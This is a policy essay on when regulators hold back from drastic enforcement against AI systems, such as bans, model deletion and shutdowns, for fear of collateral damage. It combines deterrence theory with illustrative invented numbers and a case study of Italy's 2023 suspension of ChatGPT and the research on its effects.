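# When fear of disruptive side effects stops regulators from using AI enforcement powers

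## The strongest powers over AI and the damage their use can cause

A fine falls on the company that makes an AI system, but an order to switch the system off also harms everyone who uses it. Governments have a range of powers to halt AI systems and have used some of them. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT, and California suspended a robotaxi company's permits. In other cases an authority had such a power but did not use it, or chose something milder, possibly because of the damage to bystanders. If so, AI law has a problem, because a company has little reason to fear an order that it expects nobody to give.

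A drastic measure is an order that stops a whole product, model, company activity or facility. Collateral damage is the harm an enforcement measure does to people other than the offender. Dependence is how much users, firms or the state would suffer if a system stopped working. The greater the dependence, the more collateral damage a drastic measure does.

### The measures

| Measure | What the order does | Who can give it |
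|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids a service, or one kind of activity by a company | Data protection authorities in the EU; the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), through settlements |
| Restriction | Limits where, to whom or for what a company may supply a product | The European Commission, for general-purpose AI models |
| Withdrawal | Stops further supply of a product | The European Commission, for the same models |
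| Recall | Stops supply and also takes back, disables or repairs what is already in use | The European Commission, for the same models; the US road safety regulator, for cars |
| Licence suspension | Removes for a time the permission that an activity needs | California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for driverless cars |
| Export control | Forbids the sale of chips or other technology to foreign buyers without a permit | The US Department of Commerce |
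| Model deletion | Makes a company destroy a trained model | The FTC, through settlements; South Korea's data protection authority |
| Compute shutdown | Switches off the data centres or hardware on which an AI system runs | Unsettled: Britain considered such a power over data centres and rejected it |

The Commission's powers date from August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence of powers that starts with requests for documents and ends with restriction, withdrawal and recall.

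The measures differ in how easily an authority can reverse them. It can restore a suspended licence or let a withdrawn product return, but a company that has deleted a model must train it again to get it back. The measures also differ in breadth. Barring a product from a whole country is drastic, while turning off a single feature is an intermediate measure, meaning a binding step between a warning and a drastic measure. Export controls are unusual because the foreign customers who lose the product often have no vote or other say in the country that gives the order.

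### Who else gets hurt

The most obvious damage is to users, who lose a service. The harm depends on what they used it for and how quickly they can replace it. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot can try another the same day, but someone who has kept months of work inside one product may not be able to retrieve it before losing access.

Shutting down a model also harms the many companies whose software passes customers' requests to another company's model and returns the answers. Their software stops working when the model does, whether or not they did anything wrong. A business that only sends instructions to the model can often send them to a rival's model instead, but one that has fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on its own examples, has to repeat that work.

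An order can also disable something that keeps people safe. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, advises governments to strengthen defences where they can, and one of its examples is AI coding agents that find and patch security holes in software. If a regulator shuts down the model that such an agent runs on, the patching stops, while attackers who use a different model can continue.

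Finally, people who lose a service may move to a more dangerous one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a regulator blocks a chatbot with 100 users, each facing one unit of risk. Forty stop using chatbots and 60 move to an unmoderated one that is twice as risky. Total risk rises from 100 units to 120, so the block increases the risk it was meant to reduce. If the substitute were only one and a half times as risky, the total would fall to 90. Whether a block reduces risk therefore depends on where users go, which the regulator usually has to guess.

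An enforcement order can disrupt services and lose companies business, and regulators have to weigh those losses against the safety it adds. It can also make security functions fail or lead people to use bad substitutes. These effects reduce safety, so even a regulator who cares only about safety has to count them.

Using these powers causes more damage when the target is a general-purpose or foundation model. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, and other companies then adapt it to their own purposes, many of which the developer never thought of. An order that withdraws the model in response to one of those uses also stops all the others.

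Curl and Rozenshtein argue that, as a general rule, measures get blunter the further upstream they apply, toward the chips and data and away from the final use. They note that the ability that lets a model write a phishing email also lets it write honest marketing copy, and that detailed knowledge of virology can help make a weapon or a vaccine. A compute shutdown is near the top of the chain, a limit on one app is near the bottom, and an order against a model is in between. But forbidding one use while allowing the others requires somebody to monitor what users are doing, which Curl and Rozenshtein concede may be hard at scale.

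The way companies build AI products makes enforcement more disruptive. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues find that AI supply chains (the outside models, data and tools behind a finished product) lack modularity and redundancy. Without these, a buyer can't easily replace one supplier's part with another's.

### The FTC's deletion orders

Of the drastic measures used against AI models themselves, model deletion has the clearest track record, mostly through orders from the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that a model remains after its training data is deleted, so a company that has to delete only the data keeps much of what it gained by breaking the law. The FTC first ordered model deletion in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested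 Facebook users' data and was already defunct by the time of the order.

The next case was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to use face recognition only if users turned it on, but had turned it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required it to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos.

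In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled FTC charges that their weight-loss app for children as young as eight had collected children's data without parental permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. There may have been no such algorithms. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022) pointed out that nobody had alleged that Kurbo trained an algorithm on the data.

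The Rite Aid settlement of December 2023 went further than the earlier cases, as it concerned how a company used its system rather than how it got its data. Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees acting on them followed customers, searched them and called the police. The company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties, which the FTC had not charged, to do the same.

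These orders seem to have done bystanders little harm. The consultancy had already shut down and had no customers left, and the drugstore can sell medicine without the algorithms derived from its security cameras. But the orders are worded broadly. The FTC's formula covers any work product that originated "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. If one document in a million was unlawful, the company would have to delete the whole model, even if that document added nothing to the model's value and harmed nobody. The formula also doesn't require anyone to consider whether the company knew, or what the model is worth to others. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, the company's culpability, the hardship on each side and the alternatives.

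In a forthcoming article, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* ("algorithmic disgorgement" is another name for model deletion), Christina Lee, a law scholar at George Washington University, examines how deletion orders affect the AI supply chain. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Lee thinks these orders often harm innocent parties instead of the wrongdoer. The firm that broke the law may have supplied data to the model's developer or misused a finished product, and either way it loses no model of its own. The order instead harms the developer and everyone who has built on the model for unrelated purposes.

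Lee also distinguishes a penalty for how a model was made from something closer to a product recall, which targets the harm a model does in use. The FTC's orders combine the two. Recalls in other industries come in steps, from warning labels and small repairs up to ending production and giving refunds, but deletion has no such steps. Lee accepts that deletion may be right where the offence is egregious or the potential harm great. In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss alternatives that include injunctions against particular uses and machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing the influence of chosen data from a model without retraining it from scratch.

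These powers have apparently not yet been used against a large general-purpose model. Jotwell lists the FTC's targets after Cambridge Analytica as Everalbum, Weight Watchers, the doorbell-camera maker Ring, the school platform Edmodo, Rite Aid and the antivirus company Avast. In January 2025, South Korea's data protection authority ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model, but that model only rated how likely customers were to run short of funds. No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote. The nearest thing to a test is the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which the newspaper asks for the destruction of OpenAI's models among other remedies. *Disgorgement & Destruction* (Roberts, 2026) describes the case as pending and suggests that plaintiffs who seek such remedies may simply want to force negotiations.

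Lee's argument about foundation models is therefore a prediction. I think most readers would agree it is a good one, given how many products share a few models, but nobody has yet measured the damage from such an order.

 

The lack of a test case does not show that regulators feared the damage either. The FTC got almost all its orders by consent from companies with little to lose, and a large developer would probably have challenged the agency's authority in court.

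Data protection authorities have lately preferred to negotiate with the big developers. Britain's regulator obtained data protection improvements from ten of the largest foundation model developers, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). Ireland's regulator obtained commitments from large technology companies not to train AI on private messages in Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. Deletion is still an option in the United States, where the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a framework for litigators, recommends data deletion and disgorgement among other remedies for harm from social media and chatbots.

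Kaminski notes that the FTC used deletion orders more often after the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that one of the agency's main legal routes did not let it recover companies' past profits. She suspects that some commissioners were building a replacement for the tool they had lost. If she is right, the FTC turned to a severe measure partly because it could no longer use a milder one.

### Four reasons to leave a power unused

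Fear of side effects is only one possible reason a regulator takes no drastic action against a company that breaks the rules. The regulator may think an order would be futile because the company or its users would get around it. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the Chinese firms that responded to American export controls on advanced chips by developing models that need less computing power. The regulator may also be unable to reach an offender who is abroad or anonymous, or may lack statutory authority for the order. No American statute deals specifically with model deletion, and the FTC has relied on its general powers. Political or industrial preferences can also lead to leniency. A government worried about competition with China may want a few strong domestic AI companies, or "national champions", and go easy on them for that reason.

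These explanations call for different remedies. A regulator that holds back for fear of side effects should become more willing to act if it can use a narrower measure or allow a wind-down period, which gives users time to move to an alternative before the order takes full effect. Neither option helps against a company outside the regulator's jurisdiction or sways a government that wants the company to win. The explanations also overlap. When users move to another service, the order is futile if the old harm continues there, and users suffer collateral damage if the new service is worse.

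Four questions help to sort out any particular case:

- What power did the authority have?
- What did it do?
- What reason did it put on record?
- What milder measure was available?

Fear of side effects can explain why an authority didn't use a power only if it had that power, so this has to be checked first. The reasons officials record should be treated with some suspicion, because officials can choose which reason to give and often give none for an order they never issued. In 2022, for example, Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy any neural network trained or improved with biometric data that the company had captured unlawfully from Texans. The 2024 settlement left that demand out. Either concern for Facebook's users or ordinary bargaining would explain the omission.

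## Why a penalty too costly to use may fail to deter

Suppose a regulator can only write a letter to a company that breaks the rules or shut it down. A letter is too weak for a serious offence and a shutdown is too harsh for most others, so the company may reasonably expect nothing worse than letters. Scholars of regulation described this problem decades before AI laws existed, and they usually recommend giving the regulator penalties in between.

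### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known version of that remedy comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They arranged a regulator's sanctions in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base, with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then fines the company, then prosecutes it, then suspends its licence or shuts its plant, and as a last resort revokes the licence. The pyramid narrows toward the top because Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the bottom. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) reports that many governments and regulators use some version of it. An enforcement ladder is a set of measures ordered by severity, which a regulator climbs if the offender does not comply. The backstop power is the most severe measure on the ladder, and its purpose is to make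 the milder ones effective.

The regulator should play tit for tat: cooperate while the company cooperates, get tougher when it cheats, and relent when it complies again. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an early statement of the theory, starts from the premise that some companies obey the law only when it is profitable, but most obey it most of the time because it is the law. Companies that obey only for profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes loses the goodwill of the others. A mining inspectorate that mostly punishes also spends more time on court cases than on inspecting mines.

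Braithwaite also observed that many agencies have no ladder of sanctions and only one effective power, which is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that it is politically impossible and morally unacceptable for all but the most extraordinary offences, so the agency's demand to "cooperate or else" has little credibility. Making the single sanction harsher makes the demand even less credible. Ayres and Braithwaite compared this to drink-driving laws with mandatory prison terms, under which many police officers decline to make arrests.

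An agency that never uses its strongest power may still be getting results from it. When Braithwaite and colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law, one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and suggested that the severity of their top sanction pushed companies to cooperate at the lower levels of enforcement. The group included the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which could revoke television licences, a kind of sanction he thought too drastic to threaten. Its disuse could mean that broadcasters feared it and complied, or that they no longer believed the tribunal would use it. Telling which would require evidence of how broadcasters behaved, and Braithwaite acknowledged that his data could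 not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals.

### Threats and promises that are costly to keep

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same difficulty in bargaining and nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explained that some threats commit the threatener to an act he would never have a reason to perform. The threatener wants the other side to believe the threat, because he does not have to carry it out if it works. If it fails, carrying it out only hurts both sides. A threat is credible if the target expects the threatener to carry it out when the target does not comply.

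A severe threat can still deter people who believe it. Schelling's example is a long prison term for overstaying at a parking meter, which would work well unless drivers found it too awful to be real. It also matters little who would suffer more. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that pedestrians stop trucks by stepping out in front of them, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian more. The public's losses from shutting down an AI service therefore needn't weaken the threat of a shutdown, provided the company believes the regulator would carry it out.

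Schelling offered several ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the one who made it. One is to stake a reputation on it. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a private motorist because it has other claims to settle, and backing down on one would weaken its position in the rest. Another is to give up the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it must stand and fight, and the enemy knows it. A law can similarly limit a regulator's choice. Baldwin and Black cite an American statute that sets out what the banking regulator should do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. But automatic penalties also hit cases that nobody foresaw, and the more bystanders an order would hurt, the more reason a legislature has to let the regulator decide case by case.

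A threatener can also split one large threat into several small ones. Ending all foreign aid to a country may be so painful for both governments that the recipient doesn't believe it will happen. If the donor instead cuts the aid slightly for each small misuse of funds, the recipient will probably expect the next cut after the first few. The logic of the pyramid is similar. Schelling pointed out that offenders can also split up their offenses. If the only available punishment is huge, they can keep each step too small to provoke it. If a regulator can only ban products, an AI company could loosen its safeguards a little every month and never do enough at once to justify a ban.

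The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a similar problem with government policy in general. Their paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a government that would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it won't pay for dams or levees. But people know that the government will protect the houses once they are there, so they build them, and the government builds the levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the simplest rule that would prevent this, "no flood relief, period", which is easy to state but hard to keep to when a flood has stranded families.

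The mathematical version has two periods. In the first, people choose how much to build, x₁, based on their expectation of later policy, π₂. In the second, the government chooses π₂ to maximise social welfare, taking x₁ as given because the houses already exist. It therefore ignores how the expectation of π₂ affected x₁. Choosing the best policy at each moment gives the best result overall only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to welfare. The government considers all the future consequences of its decision, but it cannot make later governments consider how people's expectations of them affect choices today. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) describes this time consistency problem as affecting many policy decisions.

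If companies that build their businesses on another company's AI model expect a regulator to spare the model for their sake, they have less reason to pay for a second supplier. They then depend on the model so heavily that the regulator does have to spare it, as they expected.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, shows how these ideas fit together. A company can gain 5 by breaking a rule. The regulator detects half of all violations and has two measures for responding to them.

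| | Drastic measure | Intermediate measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | 100 | 15 |
| Cost to the public | 40 | 2 |
| Harm averted | 10 | 8 |
| Immediate net effect on the public | −30 | +6 |
| Expected penalty, if the regulator always uses the measure on detection | 50 | 7.5 |

The drastic measure, a shutdown, leaves the public 30 units worse off. A regulator that cares only about the public will use it only if it prevents at least 30 units of harm from future violations. If each violation does 10 units of harm, one shutdown has to prevent at least three more. If the company knows that it can't, the company expects no penalty and breaks the rule.

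The intermediate measure leaves the public 6 better off even if nobody else learns from it, so the regulator will use it. The company obeys because the expected penalty of 7.5 is larger than the 5 it would gain by disobeying. The measure that costs the company 15 therefore deters better than the one that costs it 100.

This result depends on the company being certain that the regulator won't use the drastic measure. If the company instead believes there is some chance, q, that the regulator will shut it down after catching it, its expected penalty is half of 100q, or 50q. That exceeds the gain of 5 when q is above 10%, so the drastic measure then deters without a milder one.

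The 10% matches a formula of Schelling's. A target that gains 1 by defying a threat, but has a net loss of X if the threatener carries it out, will comply if the chance of this exceeds 1/(1 + X). In the model, breaking the rule is worth 5 if shutdowns never happen and −45 if they always follow detection. The loss is nine times the gain, so X is 9 and the threshold is one in ten. Schelling advised using the lowest probability that still works, because threats sometimes fail for reasons that nobody controls. If a regulator used the drastic measure after one detected violation in ten, the average harm to the public per detected violation would be 3, instead of the 30 from using it every time.

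A company often can't tell what an agency, a court or a minister will do under pressure. This uncertainty can have the same deterrent effect as choosing cases by lottery, which no regulator would do. Schelling made the related point that each side had to fear nuclear war partly because neither could be sure of controlling events in a crisis.

The company must also keep believing the threat after seeing how the regulator responds to violations. A company with no prior view might use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened, adding two to the number of times it could have happened, and dividing the first sum by the second. After nine detected violations without a shutdown, the estimate is 1/11, or about 9%, which is too low for the threat to deter the company.

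If the gain from breaking the rule is 20 instead of 5, the intermediate measure fails. Even perfect detection wouldn't help, because a certain loss of 15 is still less than 20. The regulator needs either a much larger fine, of more than 40 at the original rate of detection, or the drastic measure, which now deters the company only if it sees more than a 40% chance of a shutdown. If the regulator can impose the intermediate measure and then shut down companies that carry on, that figure falls to 25%, because the two penalties add up. So a milder measure can make the threat of a shutdown more effective, but it can't replace that threat when breaking the rules is very profitable.

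### How dependence changes the calculation

In the model, the disruption a shutdown causes the public is fixed, but in practice it grows as a service gains users. In a new example with invented numbers, a shutdown would prevent 30 units of harm and cause 5 units of disruption at first. The disruption doubles every six months, so after t months it is 5 × 2^(t/6). The net benefit of a shutdown falls from 25 at the start to 10 after a year, when the disruption reaches 20. The disruption passes 30 after 6 × log₂6 months, or about 15.5, and at 18 months a shutdown would do 10 units more harm than it prevents. A regulator that opened an investigation at launch and took 18 months to complete it would finish too late for a shutdown to be worthwhile.

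A harm of 60 instead of 30 would extend the period by only six months, and so would halving the cost of a shutdown, perhaps by making sure that users have an alternative. It matters more whether the harm also grows. If the averted harm started at 30 and doubled every year, the cost would overtake it after 31 months. If the harm doubled every six months, as the cost does, the cost would never overtake it. A service that does damage in proportion to its use may therefore remain worth stopping however many people rely on it.

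A regulator can lose the practical ability to act while its legal powers stay the same. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organisation may still have legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested transition procedures make it easier to stop using the system.

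*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes why the people who would have to order a shutdown may refuse even when they see that a system should go offline. Their organisation may earn money from the system, or essential services may run on it. They may also have staked their reputations on it, or face powerful interests that want it to continue. Only some of these reasons involve fear of collateral damage. An official who championed an AI project, for example, may protect it even if its users could easily switch to another.

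Dependence may also grow in jumps. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a small improvement in AI, past a critical threshold, can lead a society to delegate nearly everything and lose its own skills. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover. That figure is hard to believe, since people learn most occupations in years, and it comes from the model's assumptions rather than from any measurement. A jump in dependence is more plausible, and a regulator that waits for dependence to become visible might act too late. *The enrichment paradox* suggests regular practice without AI, like fire drills.

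Governments could also limit dependence on AI companies before it forms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes obligations that increase with a company's importance to society, to keep AI companies from becoming "too big to fail". It also proposes support for new competitors.

### Objections to ladders

After studying enforcement at Britain's environment ministry in 2005, Baldwin and Black doubted that regulators climb the pyramid as the theory predicts. An agency may lack the legal tools for the next step, or the support of courts, politicians and the public. It may fear how businesses will react. It may also know too little about how a company responded to the last measure to judge whether a tougher one is due. Responsibility is often divided, so a company gets different demands from different agencies and can't tell which to take seriously. The same confusion could arise with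 a chatbot, which can fall under data protection, consumer and AI law at the same time.

Tit for tat also needs repeated encounters, which are rare in some industries. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a regulator may face each of them over a serious violation once in several years, so it has little chance to show that it will escalate its penalties. But the developers watch one another closely, so one well-known case could teach all of them that it will.

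Enforcement ladders work badly for some kinds of risk. Baldwin and Black argue that where harm could be catastrophic, the regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels. The same holds for harm that arrives quickly. Suppose that a system does 10 units of harm a month, that shutting it down would do 40 units of harm to the public, and that a regulator spends two months on each of three lower steps. If the company ignores all three, the public suffers 60 units of harm before the shutdown and then another 40 from it, whereas an immediate shutdown would have done only the 40. Ladders work even less well when harm is irreversible. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no later order can retrieve the copies.

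Defenders of the pyramid have conceded part of this. Baldwin and Black report that Braithwaite later matched the regulator's response to the type of company, with negotiation for the virtuous, deterrence for the calculating, and immediate loss of the licence for the incompetent or irrational. But the regulator must then know which type it faces, and companies have a strong incentive to look virtuous.

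A milder measure may also make the regulator less likely to go beyond it. In the invented example, a regulator with only the drastic measure needed future deterrence worth 30 to justify a shutdown. With the intermediate measure available, a shutdown also means giving up that measure's net benefit of 6, so the extra deterrence has to be worth 36. The new measure therefore makes escalation harder to justify, even though it adds to the company's expected penalty. This doesn't matter for a company that gains 5, because the intermediate measure is enough to deter it. But it could weaken deterrence for a company that gains 20, if that company concludes that the regulator will now never go further.

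Ordinary enforcement practice also makes severe penalties less likely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that duties which look absolute in law become less strict once a regulator publishes guidance. Enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed the guidance need only correct the failure for the future. Because even the best governance system reduces risk without removing it, regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. This is often fair to the company, but it gives the regulator little reason to go beyond the lower steps of enforcement until failures have accumulated.

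Another objection is that the pyramid is unfair. Baldwin and Black cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who argues that it treats companies according to how well they cooperate, however serious the offence. A company that does widespread harm and apologises may receive a lighter penalty than a stubborn one that commits a trivial offence.

*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* concludes that the "benign big gun", the idea that a harsher penalty at the top of the enforcement pyramid always brings more cooperation at the bottom, fails as a general theory. It cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to a regime is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective. Armed struggle is very different from suspending a company's licence, so this doesn't refute the pyramid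 for companies, but it is a reason to check in each field whether a severe backstop power helps.

### Predictions for the AI cases

Supporters of ladders of penalties would expect a regulator with only a drastic measure to use it on small or new services and spare those that many people depend on. Companies would notice and delay complying. If the regulator had a workable intermediate measure, supporters would expect it to use that measure early and most companies to comply before it turned to anything harsher.

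Someone who puts more weight on uncertainty would expect companies to give way to a drastic threat even where no milder measure exists, because even a modest chance of losing a whole market would frighten them. A case where a regulator immediately shut down a popular service and the company quickly fixed the problem would support this view. Baldwin and Black's objections point to a different failure, in which regulators have a full range of penalties but stop at the moderate ones, and the companies with the most to gain carry on and treat the fines as a cost of doing business.

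If fear of side effects is the real reason regulators hold back, they should do so more as users come to depend more on a service. Other motives would produce a different pattern. An agency that lacks jurisdiction will leave a service alone whether it is small or large, and a government protecting a national champion will spare it even when its users could easily switch.

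## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that strangers might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about the bug in the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March its president signed an urgent order against the company. ChatGPT had been public for four months and had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy.

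The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four findings. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about people, which breaks the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

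The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until its investigation was over. This was not strictly a ban on ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The GDPR also lets an authority issue a warning or order specific fixes, but the Garante did not try either of these first. It sent OpenAI its first formal questions on 4 April, five days after the order.

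### From a full stop to a list of fixes

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and its managers spoke with the Garante's board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, some of them overlapping, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. OpenAI's responses appear in the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, the Garante's decision fining the company.

| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
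|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains on personal data, and show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Published a new privacy policy and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Let people correct false output about them, or have the data erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Offered a form and an email address, and said it was still researching correction |
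| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask Italian users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Refused under-13s, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed |
| Submit a plan for real age checks | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Suggested several methods in May and named a contractor on 29 September |
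| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without agreeing them first |

The Garante promised to suspend the ban as soon as OpenAI had met the conditions due on 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned the same day, after about four weeks offline.

The April conditions made the dispute much narrower. In March the Garante had questioned whether OpenAI could lawfully train on Italians' data at all, which a company can't settle in a month. In April it asked mostly for notices, forms and a different legal justification, and it didn't require OpenAI to retrain or delete a model. The Garante also accepted partial fixes. A child could get past the age question by typing a false date of birth, and in 2024 the Garante still considered the problem of false output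 far from solved.

OpenAI met the conditions for restoring ChatGPT in Italy within 17 days. It did worse on the information campaign, which was due after the service had returned. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign's content with it, and doubted that the later proposals would reach enough people. This is consistent with the idea that a company works hardest to comply while its service is suspended, though one campaign is weak evidence.

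The case also supports the view that a drastic measure can bring quick compliance without milder steps first. But OpenAI risked losing more than the Italian market. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that regulators in France, Germany and Spain were discussing whether AI complied with EU privacy law. The fixes cost little compared with losing those markets too.

### How much the ban disrupted work

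The ban gave economists a natural experiment, because Italians lost ChatGPT while their neighbours kept it. The main studies use difference-in-differences. They measure how much Italian activity changed when the ban began, then subtract the change in similar countries over the same days. The result is the estimated effect of the ban, provided nothing else affected that activity in Italy alone.

The most alarming estimate came within weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. According to the abstract, Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the suspension. That figure covers only the chance that a user published a finished version of some software on a given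 day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their other activity showed no significant change, and the effect had gone by the next three business days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had spent those two days finding ways to bypass the block. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of Italian searches for VPNs was 52 points above its expected level on a 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, was about 9% higher over the week.

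A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) covers more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, over four working days before the ban and four after it. It finds no significant effect on output overall, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as such, but admit that it may just have been a distraction.

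Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a few days is too short a period to study software work, which cycles through design, coding and testing. They tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%.

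The ban's measured effect on output was a halving, no change or a 6% drop, depending on what the researchers counted and for how long. I would put most weight on the 6%, because it covers the whole ban and several kinds of work, although a longer period also gives other differences between countries more time to affect the estimate. All three studies cover only public code. They also measure the loss of ChatGPT alone, because Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, or the rival chatbots Claude and Bard.

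Investors seem to have expected much worse. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian companies more exposed to generative AI with less exposed ones, using matched companies elsewhere in Europe as a control. The more exposed companies underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to a summary of the study published under the same title by Mirova, an asset manager. The gap between the prices at which investors would buy and sell Italian shares also widened, especially for companies that few analysts followed.

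That fall in share prices is too large to represent four weeks of lost work. A company worth 15 times its annual profit should lose only about 0.5% of its value if it loses all its profit for four weeks. Investors must have feared a longer or wider restriction, or other news hit the same companies in the same month. Share prices can be evidence that investors were worried, but they don't measure how much work Italian companies lost.

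The version published in an accounting journal, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts. Bertomeu and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. This is better evidence of disruption than the share prices because it compares people doing the same job on the same company, some with ChatGPT and some without.

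All these figures come from ChatGPT's first months. People use AI far more now, and many companies have built models into their products and daily work, so the Italian results are probably a poor guide to the effects of a four-week suspension today.

### Replika and the loss of a companion

On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it acted against OpenAI, the Garante used the same power against Replika, a much smaller service in which people talk to an AI companion they can treat as a friend or romantic partner. It ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check.

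That same month Luka removed erotic role play from the app, and many users were distraught. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), using online posts and experiments. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and those who felt this most strongly were more likely to mourn it. Users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

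It is unclear whether the order caused this distress. The Garante had ordered a halt in Italy but had not demanded that Luka remove a feature, and users elsewhere lost the feature too. But the case shows a kind of harm that studies of programmers and share prices miss. Someone attached to a particular companion has no substitute for it. The case also shows that changing one feature, which regulators would normally consider a mild measure, can hurt users badly. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

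### The fine against OpenAI and its annulment

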